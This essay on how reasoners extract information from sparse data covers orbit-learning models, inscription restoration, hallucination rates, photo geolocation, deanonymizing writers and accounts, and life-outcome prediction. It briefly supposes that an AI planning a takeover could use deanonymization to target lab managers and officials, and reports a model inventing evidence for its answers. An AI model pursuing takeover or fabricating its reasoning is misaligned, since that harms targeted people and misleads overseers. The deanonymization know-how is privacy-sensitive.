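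in which the force does not depend on distance at all. A comparison learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the examples of forces were good enough. The trouble lay in what the model assumed when it had to go beyond them.

A learner's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalize beyond its data, plays much the same role as a prior. Vafa and colleagues studied this bias in models trained on the board game Othello. When they asked a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got some of the pieces wrong, yet the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had learned little about the board beyond what its training task required.

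In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure on orbits to a few design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated words, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so the model would learn to cope with small errors. The new model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had, but still did not find Newton's law.

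The forces appeared only when the researchers limited the model to the two most recent positions, which are all that Newton's laws require. Its internal activity then encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a model given 100 positions. This small change determined whether the model learned Kepler's description or Newton's. But the researchers already knew Newton's law when they made the change, and they found the forces inside the model by looking for them.

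The model that fitted ellipses was also better at predicting orbits, because using more positions made it less sensitive to noise. The best prior for predicting orbits was therefore a poor one for working out the force. Similarly, a model could predict ordinary harvests very accurately but give a planner wrong predictions about what villagers would do after a flood.

### Gaps in Latin inscriptions

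Historians often have only part of an inscription and have to guess the rest from similar texts. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) introduced a model that helps them do this. Aeneas draws on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. The newsletter Data Phoenix gives its accuracy on several tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Restore a gap of up to ten characters | correct text among the top 20 suggestions 73% of the time |
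| Restore a gap of unknown length | correct text among the top 20 suggestions 58% of the time |
| Name the Roman province, out of 62 | correct 72% of the time |
| Date the inscription | within 13 years of historians' estimates |

The classical Latin alphabet had 23 letters, which can form about 41 trillion different strings of ten. The model's list of 20 includes the right one in 73% of cases, which shows how much a prior can narrow the possibilities. This measure is generous, because a historian still has to choose from the list. Accuracy falls when the model also has to infer how much text is missing, which is common with broken stones.

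Much of this success presumably comes from stock phrases. Roman epitaphs and dedications are full of them, and a few surviving letters may be enough to identify one. Names are much harder to restore. If the missing part of a stone held the only record of who paid for a bath-house, Aeneas could suggest names common in that province at the time, but nothing in the other 176,000 inscriptions would show which was right.

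### Knowing which answers come from the prior

A reasoner is well calibrated if the things it considers 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, but a reasoner can have it without knowing anything about the case at hand. If one bridge in ten is down in a region, a planner that gives every bridge there a 10% chance of being down is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which bridges are down.

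A good reasoner therefore tracks how much of each answer comes from the prior. Fay and Herriot's method does this with explicit weights, which were 50% for the survey and 50% for the region in the 32% estimate. A planner that knows these weights can work out what more evidence would be worth. Visiting another 75 households would raise the survey's weight from 50% to 80% and cut the typical error from 5.7 percentage points to 3.6.

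Current language models often give an answer when they should admit that they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

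Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The next OpenAI models did worse, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The models with the most correct answers do not guess the least. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score can be used to estimate the breakdown of each model's answers. The figures below are for each model's high or maximum effort setting.

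| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers. If a single mistake would reveal a planner's secret, the planner might do better with Argon.

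A model can use good judgement and still guess wrong. Under the net score, a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and no answer scores zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Even a perfectly calibrated model following this rule would get some answers wrong. The test also records only a model's answers, and a model may estimate its own uncertainty fairly well and answer anyway. Still, Argon's low rate shows that developers can build a model that rarely guesses when it lacks the answer.

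## Identifying a person or place from fragments

Tests that measure how often models guess use questions without clues, so a model can answer only from memory. A model that is also given a photograph or a few paragraphs of prose can do much more with the same memory. It can attempt identification, which means picking the right member of a known set of candidates. Identification provides the strongest evidence so far that AI can extract a great deal from sparse data.

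Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, located a country road from a picture. GeoGuessr is an online game in which players see a Google Street View image and guess where it was taken. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or the neighbouring Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu chose Galicia and was right.

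Each clue eliminated some candidates, and Casapu already knew all the candidates. Reconstruction is different because it requires working out a fact that nobody has listed. For example, knowing about Galician signposts would not help someone work out what the family in the red-roofed house is quarrelling about.

### Placing photographs

Current models are very good at this kind of identification. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test on 6,000 social media photographs from across the continents. The models had only the picture, with no web search, other tools or location data from the file.

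| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

In GeoGuessr duels, the median error was 151 km for players in the top 0.01% and 1,714 km for players in the much lower Gold Division. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures. Street View images always show places a camera car could go, and the players could turn around and move along the road, which gave them more information than a single frame.

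*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on Street View images alone. The three experts, including Casapu, named the right country 90% to 97% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 91% of the time. The experts sometimes used a compass, which the models did not have, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Casapu thinks only a handful of players can still beat the top models, and that soon nobody will.

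All the models in Anthropic's test saw the same photographs, so the improvement from 181 km to 37 km came entirely from interpreting them better. Anthropic attributes it to better vision and better knowledge of the world. One picture showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stag's Head. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand and guessed Melbourne and Wellington. Mythos 5 identified Cape Town by combining clues in the picture with background knowledge.

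This result favours Yudkowsky's argument that ordinary reasoners leave most of their evidence unused, since the photographs already contained the extra information. But using it required a good deal of prior knowledge about Cape Town, which a model could have only because people had written about the city and photographed it.

### How many bits a location is worth

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. A circle with a radius of 37 km covers 4,300 of them, or about one part in 35,000. Picking out one such circle therefore takes

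log₂(35,000) ≈ 15 bits

if every part of the land is equally likely. A circle with a radius of 1 km is one part in 47 million, which takes 25.5 bits.

These figures overstate how much information the model gets from a typical picture, because people take far more photographs in Paris than in the Sahara. Suppose that half of all photographs come from 1% of the land (an invented figure). A 37 km circle inside that 1% then has a prior probability of about one in 700, so the picture has to supply only 9.5 bits to pick it out, and the model's prior supplies the rest.

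A median error of 37 km also means that half of the guesses fall outside the circle. Someone who knows the model's record and hears its guess can give the circle a probability of 50%, but has to spread the other 50% over everywhere else. If a miss could be anywhere on land, and all land was equally likely to begin with, the gain is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 × 35,000) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5) ≈ 6.5 bits

The true gain is probably higher, since many misses will at least be in the right country and almost a quarter of the guesses are within 1 km. But even a few bits per picture can be enough, since ten bits would pick out one village from a list of 1,000.

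### Lawns, dorm rooms and Kyrgyzstan

Anthropic removed photographs that were impossible to place, such as extreme close-ups, so its results apply only to pictures that contain clues. Older, less formal tests show how models perform without such clues. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander gave o3, then OpenAI's latest model, increasingly difficult pictures. All but the first were personal photographs that had never been online.

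The most famous success was with a picture of rocks in Nepal, with the flag of an imaginary country planted among them. The model correctly placed it within 8 km of a point just north-east of the village of Gorak Shep. For a bare plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, it named the right region but chose a spot 110 miles away. It placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. It also placed a Californian dorm room in Ohio, though it correctly dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007.

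Alexander then showed o3 the whole house that the lawn belonged to. The model placed it on a specific street in Richfield, Minnesota. Alexander looked up the street and found it uncannily similar to the old neighbourhood in Michigan. Newer models would probably do better on some of these pictures, and might spot a detail that distinguishes the two suburbs. But if builders put up the same houses in both states and the picture shows nothing else, even a better model can only guess.

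Alexander collected readers' own tests in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader gave o3 a clear picture of mountains in Kyrgyzstan, with plenty of visible rock and vegetation. It guessed Colorado and, when asked to try again, still didn't suggest anywhere in Central Asia. The guesses for another reader's pictures of Siberian streets were usually thousands of kilometres off. A third reader tried ten photographs. The model named the exact resort in Costa Rica and came within 1 km in Jerusalem, but mistook central Illinois for Japan.

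That third reader concluded that o3 did well on tourist destinations, where people take many photographs. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb, and it fits the rocks in Nepal, which were near the popular trail to Everest base camp. Another reader suggested that anyone who saw a flag planted among high rocks would think of Everest. Alexander doubted that o3 had reached its answer this way, but the suggestion shows how much a good prior can help when a picture seems to contain no clues.

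Some places have far fewer photographs for a model to learn from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions in large image collections of the kind developers use to train such models. The number of captions that mentioned a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). African countries appeared in only 3.8% of captions and South American countries in 1.8%.

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance, with models scoring up to 42.7% higher on scenes from European and American videos than on scenes from Chinese ones. On 500 images with few clues, models had to choose between four countries that were mostly neighbours. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's score there by up to 2.5%, and web search lowered the older GPT-4o's by 13.2%. But web search helped on street-level questions, where the pictures contained more that a model could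 look up.

When the scene provides little evidence, models seem to rely on whatever else is in the picture. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add a person to each of 329 photographs. When the person's apparent origin did not match the region, the share of guesses within 2,500 km of the right place fell by 16% to 47%, depending on the model. Part of the drop may have come from the editing or from the person blocking the view, but control experiments indicated that these did not explain all of it. The models focused on landmarks when there were any, and otherwise on faces.

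It is reasonable to start by assuming that the people in a photograph are local, since most people in a photograph of a Korean street are Korean. For some groups, adding a person who matched the region made the guesses more accurate. But a tourist in the foreground can lead the model to guess the wrong continent, just as shrinkage improves estimates for typical villages and worsens them for unusual ones. The test covered specialised systems and models with downloadable weights, so the leading commercial models may be harder to mislead.

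### Right answers with invented reasons

Talreja and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models could explain their guesses. They collected 800 explanations from the three experts and scored the models' explanations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the experts'. The experts matched one another at about 57 on average, and the best model scored 44. As a control, they had a language model write explanations after being told the location but not shown the picture, and it scored 18. Two small models that saw the pictures scored only 22 and 24.

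Many of the explanations contained false evidence for a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine, then claimed to have confirmed the exact street on Google Maps, which it could not access. James Hays, who has worked on the problem for almost twenty years, told Georgia Tech that models seem to be "implicitly recognizing that it was Italy for many reasons" and then looking for evidence to support it. The evidence they give includes both real details from the picture and invented ones.

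A planner deciding whether to act on a model's guess can judge it better by the model's record on similar pictures than by the reasons the model gives, which may not indicate whether it is right. The experts also used small details that the models overlooked, such as distant snow poles and the striped ends of a bridge, so the pictures contained more information about their location than these models extracted.

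### Placing people by what they write

People also reveal where they live by what they write. Anthropic tested how accurately models could locate 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each user's public posts from 2010. The models had a search tool, but a monitor blocked searches for the users' own words. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, at 20 km. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km.

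The posts had been public for years, so the models might have memorized them. To check, Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than the New York guess. The 20 km figure therefore seems to reflect inference from the posts.

An error of 20 km usually means the right metropolitan area, which is impressive but much too coarse to find a house. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic looked into how:

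| What gave the user away | Users |
|---|---|
| Naming places, such as a street, a venue or a hall of residence | 95 |
| Dialect, slang, local radio, transit lines, sports teams and the like | 17 |
| Mostly lucky guesses, such as a city centre near the user's home | 23 |

The 17 users are better evidence of fine inference than the 95, who had more or less stated where they were. None of the 17 had stated their location, and the models had to combine hints that each fitted many places. The 17 make up 1% of the users in the test.

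The models differed much less here than on photographs, with median errors of 20 to 31 km compared with 37 to 385 km. This may be because they were all near the limit of what a week of posts reveals. Anthropic suspects that its own restrictions on searching held the models back, and that lifting those restrictions would reduce the errors and perhaps widen the gaps between models.

A true clue can also point to the wrong place. One user wrote a memorial post that included a grandmother's surname. Two models traced the surname to the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 km from where the user lived.

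### Linking two accounts

Anthropic also tested whether models could tell which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person. A language model wrote the posts for imaginary people, so the right answers were known. Mythos Preview did best. But the way Anthropic generated the data made a perfect score very unlikely for any reader, so an imperfect score doesn't necessarily show a weakness in the model.

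Suppose there are 100 pairs of accounts to link, and in 20 of them the second account has posted only remarks about the weather that anybody could have made, so a reader could link those pairs only by luck. A model that links the 76 pairs has found 95% of the 80 links for which there is evidence. A superintelligence could add four more, plus a few lucky guesses. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap to the estimated maximum at every level of difficulty. With real accounts nobody knows the maximum, so a low score may be due to a weak model or to weak evidence.

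Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used real accounts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 987 people who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tested whether a system built on language models could match the accounts to the profiles.

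With 1,000 candidate accounts, the system found the right account for 68.3% of people (its recall) when 90% of its answers were correct (its precision). With 89,000 candidates, recall at the same precision was still 55.2%. Picking one account out of 89,000 takes 6.5 more bits of information than picking one out of 1,000, so recall fell by only 13 percentage points on a much harder problem. Extending the trend suggests a recall of about 45% among a million candidates, though nobody has tested that. A method adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's earlier work found almost nobody at the same precision.

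Recall was much lower when people had revealed less. In a second test, the system had to match users of a large film forum on Reddit with their own activity in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, ranging from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

In both tests, every person had a matching account on the list. Outside a test, many people will have none, and every match the system proposes for them is false. If π is the share of people who do have a match on the list, then

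precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here T is the share of people who have a match whom the system links correctly, and W is the share of them whom it links to the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match whom it links to an account anyway. Suppose T is 55%, W is 5% and F is 1%. If everybody has a match, precision is 92%. If only 100 people in 10,000 have one, the system makes 55 correct links, 5 wrong ones and 99 for people who have no match, so precision falls to 35%.

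A system can compensate by answering only when the evidence is very strong. In another test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could find about 9% of the people who had a match at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one.

They acknowledge that their tests probably overstate how many people a real attempt would identify, because someone who links a forum account to a professional profile may not have been trying to hide. They also cannot rule out that the models had memorized some of the forum posts during training. But performance improved when the models reasoned more, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the results.

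### Naming an author from a page

A model can sometimes identify a writer without a list of candidates, because its training data includes the work of many writers. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 the 125-word opening of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. The model named Piper as the most likely author, and a friend got the same result on another computer. The model also named her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier.

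At roughly one bit per character, 125 words carry about 750 bits, more than twenty times the 33 needed to single out one person in the world. Most of those bits are about the television series, but a small fraction is enough to identify the author if the author's habits affect word choice. Literary scholars had already seen signs of this. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) report that language models can identify the characteristics of much shorter literary passages than was previously thought feasible.

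Others soon repeated the experiment. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 named from 1,441 words of one unpublished novel, 1,132 words of another, and as few as 124 words of a eulogy. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi reports being named about half the time from a few short messages. Stevens, a much less prominent writer, tested the model in *Claude knows who you are* with a description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject Stevens had hardly ever written about. The model named Stevens about 90% of the time on one day and about 15% the next, and Stevens could not explain the drop.

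Many other attempts failed. In the comments on *Claude knows who you are*, one reader who tried Stevens's own text reported that the model attributed it to Duncan Sabien, a better-known writer in the same online community. The model correctly named Kaj Sotala, a Finnish member of that community, several times, but he had also heard from another Finn whose writing it kept attributing to him. One reader found that a supposedly anonymous chat had included the user's approximate location, which could have helped the model. Another pointed out that if a thousand people try the experiment and it works for ten, only those ten will report their results, and they will say that anonymity is over.

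The next version of the model, Opus 4.8, refused such requests more often, and its guesses in Stevens's follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, were all wrong. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to avoid the task. Opus 4.8 had named one of them from 500 words of an unpublished post, so the ability had not disappeared altogether, and a refusal is weak evidence about what a model could infer.

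A large test in November 2026 mostly ruled out luck as the explanation for the successes. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on some 15,000 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public. The model named the right author for 55% of them, with no list of candidates and no web access. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

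Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Desai and colleagues could predict whether the model would recognise someone's work by asking it how familiar it was with that person. Reviewers for a research conference usually have published papers, and the Reddit users had left hundreds of comments, so both groups were unusually well documented.

### What a match unlocks

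Identifying a person or place from a small clue can look like reconstruction because it may give access to extensive existing records. Once a planner knows that a particular engineer wrote an unsigned post, it can add everything on record about that engineer's employer, colleagues and past opinions. The post itself supplies only the few dozen bits needed to identify the engineer.

Suppose someone in the village posts a photograph of the river without saying where it is. A model might find the location by matching the shape of the hills to the map. If the photograph shows a broken bridge, the planner learns about an important local condition because someone there recorded it.

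The traces people leave are still much richer than most of them assume. Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonyms used to work mainly because a skilled investigator needed hours to see through one, and Anthropic makes the same point about intelligence analysts' labour. In the account-linking test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess material that a person would need two and a half hours just to read.

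Identifying people this easily could help an AI planning a takeover more than the village example suggests. Many of the people who might matter to its plan, such as laboratory managers and officials, have professional profiles and years of public writing, unlike most villagers.

Piper's experiment shows that a model can mistake someone with little writing on record for a friend with more. With a close friend's permission, she gave Opus 4.7 some messages by that friend, who had written very little online. The model instead named two mutual friends, one of whom was Piper. It had recognised the style of their social circle and chosen members whose writing it could recognise. Similarly, if the schoolteacher sent the planner an unsigned letter, it might be attributed to the headman because his writing was the closest match on record.

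## What stays unpredictable with rich records

A planner that has identified someone can look up that person's file. Social scientists have tested how well rich files predict what happens in people's lives. They had far more information about each family than a distant planner is likely to find about a village, yet most of their predictions were poor. The implications for a superintelligence depend on whether the files lacked the necessary information or the methods failed to find it.

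### Two parts of a prediction error

Suppose two pupils have identical school files, and a year later one has an average grade of 2 and the other an average of 3. Anyone who works only from the files has to predict the same grade for both. The best prediction is 2.5, which is off by half a point each time. That half point is irreducible error, the error that remains for the best possible predictor using a given set of inputs. Predicting 2.8 for both is worse, because 2.8 is not the average for pupils with that file.

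Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call the additional part learning error. If a statistician squares the errors and averages them, the two parts add up exactly. The prediction of 2.8 has a mean squared error of 0.34, of which 0.25 is irreducible and 0.09 is learning error. In general,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

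Here X is the file, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right, the irreducible error, measures how much outcomes vary among people with the same file. The second, the learning error, measures how far the prediction is from those people's true average. Since f appears only in the second term, a more intelligent predictor can reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. The data-processing inequality implies the same limit for information measured in bits.

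"More data" can therefore mean more pupils or more facts about each pupil. Adding pupils makes the averages easier to learn, which reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding facts can separate pupils who used to look identical, which reduces irreducible error, but it also makes the averages harder to learn because fewer pupils have identical files.

### What a contest can measure

A single poor prediction does not show which kind of error caused it. Better evidence comes from a contest in which the organisers give many teams the same data and the same outcomes to predict, keep some of the answers back, and score every team on those. Computer scientists call this the common task method. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, point out that if every team does badly, nobody can easily blame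 the limitations of a particular researcher or method. Sivak and Stulp, who later ran a similar contest, argue that the final result probably reflects the limits of both the dataset and the people using it.

Apart from luck in the sample, the winning team's error is an upper bound on the irreducible error. The irreducible error could be much smaller if every team missed something.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

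Salganik and colleagues used a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the mothers, fathers, teachers and children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. The teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families and learn from them.

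The organisers received valid submissions from 160 teams and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is still √(1 − 0.19), or 90%, of the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

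*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that low scores are harder to interpret for rare events. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. If a well-calibrated model had an R² of 0.05, the families that were later evicted would have had an average predicted risk of about 11%, and the others just under 6%. This is a real difference, but most families on a list of likely cases would still not have been evicted.

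The winning models were only slightly better than a benchmark with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was the same outcome, or a close proxy for it, when the child was 9. The benchmark beat many of the 160 submissions, so the roughly 12,900 other variables added very little.

The teams used a variety of methods, but for every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. All the teams did well on many of the same children and badly on a few others, mostly those with unusually high or low grades. Shrinkage also tends to miss unusual cases like these.

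Six outcomes are a small sample of what someone might want to know about a family. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 facts about the families when the children were 15, training up to 15,160 models for each fact. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the facts the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. But some facts were much more predictable than others.

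| What the models had to predict at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents were married to each other | 0.63 |
| The child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median for facts about a parent alone | 0.11 |
| Median for facts about the child alone | 0.02 |
| Median for facts about friends, neighbours and other people | 0.00 |

The most predictable facts mostly change slowly or follow a regular course. A model with just two inputs, a child's sex and height for age at 9, predicted height as well as the winning model did. A planner with an old census could expect to be right about who owns a stone house, but not about who has fallen out with a neighbour.

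### What the interviews found

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best submission's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The researcher who led each interview did not know the predicted or the actual grade, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

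In *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, Salganik and Edin (2024) describe two children whose grades were much lower than the winning model predicted. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood with married parents who held steady jobs. The model predicted an average grade of 3.06, but she got 1.50. After the survey at age 9, her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. A boy they call Charles got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and during the term used for the comparison he did his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working there.

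Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small, her mother had been involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents gave her an address in the area of a better school. The data included none of this. Hennessey did worse than predicted, with 1.25 instead of 2.71. In the survey at age 9, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of the four possible answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

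Lundberg and colleagues count all four cases as irreducible error, because other children with the same survey answers had different lives. But the obstacles differ. No survey at age 9 could have recorded the death of Bella's father, because it had not happened yet. Lola's neighbour was already helping her, and an interviewer who asked the right question could have found out. In Hennessey's case, the survey included the right question but too few answer choices. Only Lola's and Hennessey's circumstances resemble the facts about the village that a planner might try to infer, because those circumstances already existed when the researchers collected the data.

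The interviews are better for identifying the kinds of things that go wrong than for measuring how much each contributes. It is easy to find a reason for a bad grade afterward, and some children who lose a father keep their grades up. The interviews also can't rule out learning error. Other answers in Lola's file might have hinted that her relatives would step in, and a better reader might have noticed.

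The interviews did not suggest a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. One boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement so the boy could pursue his interest in fitness, and no survey is likely to ask about that. Extra questions would also make learning harder. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a model with an effect for each variable and each pair of variables would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from only 2,121 families.

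### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A Dutch contest in 2024 largely avoided an obvious weakness of the American one, its small number of families. Researchers submitted over 70 models that used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak and Stulp, 2026, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*).

Some teams worked from a survey that asked people about their health, values, relationships and plans for children. Others used government registers that covered the whole population of that age, about six million people, with records of work, income, housing, family and neighbours, most going back to the mid-1990s. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. It scores the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both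 are high.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | 1,382 | about 6 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Recall: share of those births that the best model predicted | 66% | 64% |
| Precision: share of its predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated limit from biological chance | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best F1 scores were about three times those of a simple model based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. The better model still missed a third of the births.

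The last row comes from a simulation of how much chance there is in reproduction itself. Suppose a couple has a 10% chance of conceiving each month. To have a child within three years, they need to conceive in the first 27 months, and about 6% of such couples won't (0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06). At 5% a month, a quarter won't. Nobody could tell from the couples' files which ones will fail.

Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which every person's age, partnership and wish for a child were known exactly. For those with a partner who wanted a child, chance determined the month of conception and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. A few couples who did not want a child also had one by chance, when contraception failed. The researchers then predicted the simulated births from age, partnership and intentions alone. Their limit on prediction accuracy is a range because nobody knows how many births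 result from failed contraception. The high end assumes that 1% of births do, and the low end assumes 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned.

The true limit is probably lower than the simulated one. In the simulation, nobody separates, changes their mind or puts off trying, and illness and unemployment never interfere. The simulation also treats people's intentions as known, but the registers don't record them. Even a perfect model would have to infer them from people's jobs, homes and families, and nobody knows how well that could be done. So the gap between 0.59 and the simulated limit comes from missing information and sources of chance that the simulation leaves out, as well as from the models' shortcomings.

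Sivak and Stulp conclude that small samples were unlikely to be the main reason for the modest results. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes, and its predictions improved little beyond about 100,000 people, though four million were available. More sophisticated methods did not help either. A language model fine-tuned on life histories written out as text scored 0.57, as did a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events. The winner, an established method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.59. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

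A model that used only whether and when each person said they intended to have children scored 0.64 on the survey data, and just 38% of the submitted models beat it. That score is not directly comparable with the register score, because births were more common in the survey group. But when the researchers tested the best survey model and the best register model on the same people, the register model had larger errors, even though it had learned from over 4,000 times as many people. A planner that can telephone people may therefore learn more from asking the right person one question than from decades of administrative records.

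### Unpredictable from what?

Lundberg and colleagues expect that life outcomes will usually be hard to predict from surveys like theirs. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that "irreducible" easily comes to mean "impossible to predict". They argue that an outcome is unpredictable only from a given set of inputs, and that it might become trivial to predict with better ones.

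Yan and Rahal divide error differently, into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric error comes from inherent randomness, and no research will remove it. Epistemic error comes from lack of knowledge, and may be due to a poor model or to poor measurement of the inputs or the outcome. The error in Hennessey's case was irreducible for the teams, who had only her answer on a four-point scale, but Yan and Rahal would count it as epistemic because a finer scale might have removed it.

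They also argue that nobody can know how close current predictions are to the limit, because researchers cannot measure aleatoric error directly or know what data people will be able to collect in future. Until recently, for example, nobody could measure on a large scale the chemical marks that affect how genes work. This objection applies in part to the Dutch simulation, which treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as chance, though a medical test might predict some of them. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that anyone will ever have the data on individual cycles and cells needed to predict the rest.

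Lundberg and colleagues disagree with Yan and Rahal less than it seems. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error in terms of the inputs, and they also say that changing the task can lower it. Yan and Rahal are more hopeful about how far it will fall, and cite newer work with administrative data and children's essays as the beginning of high accuracy. The Dutch registers were a good test of administrative data, and they did not lead to high accuracy, at least for births.

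On the main question, Yan and Rahal's reply supports the sceptics more than it may seem to. They begin with a passage from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect to which nothing would be uncertain. That intellect had both vast intelligence and knowledge of the position of everything in nature. Yan and Rahal move the limit of prediction mainly by supplying more and better measurements, rather than more intelligence. A superintelligence with only an old census table would lack those measurements until someone made them.

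### When every method fails alike

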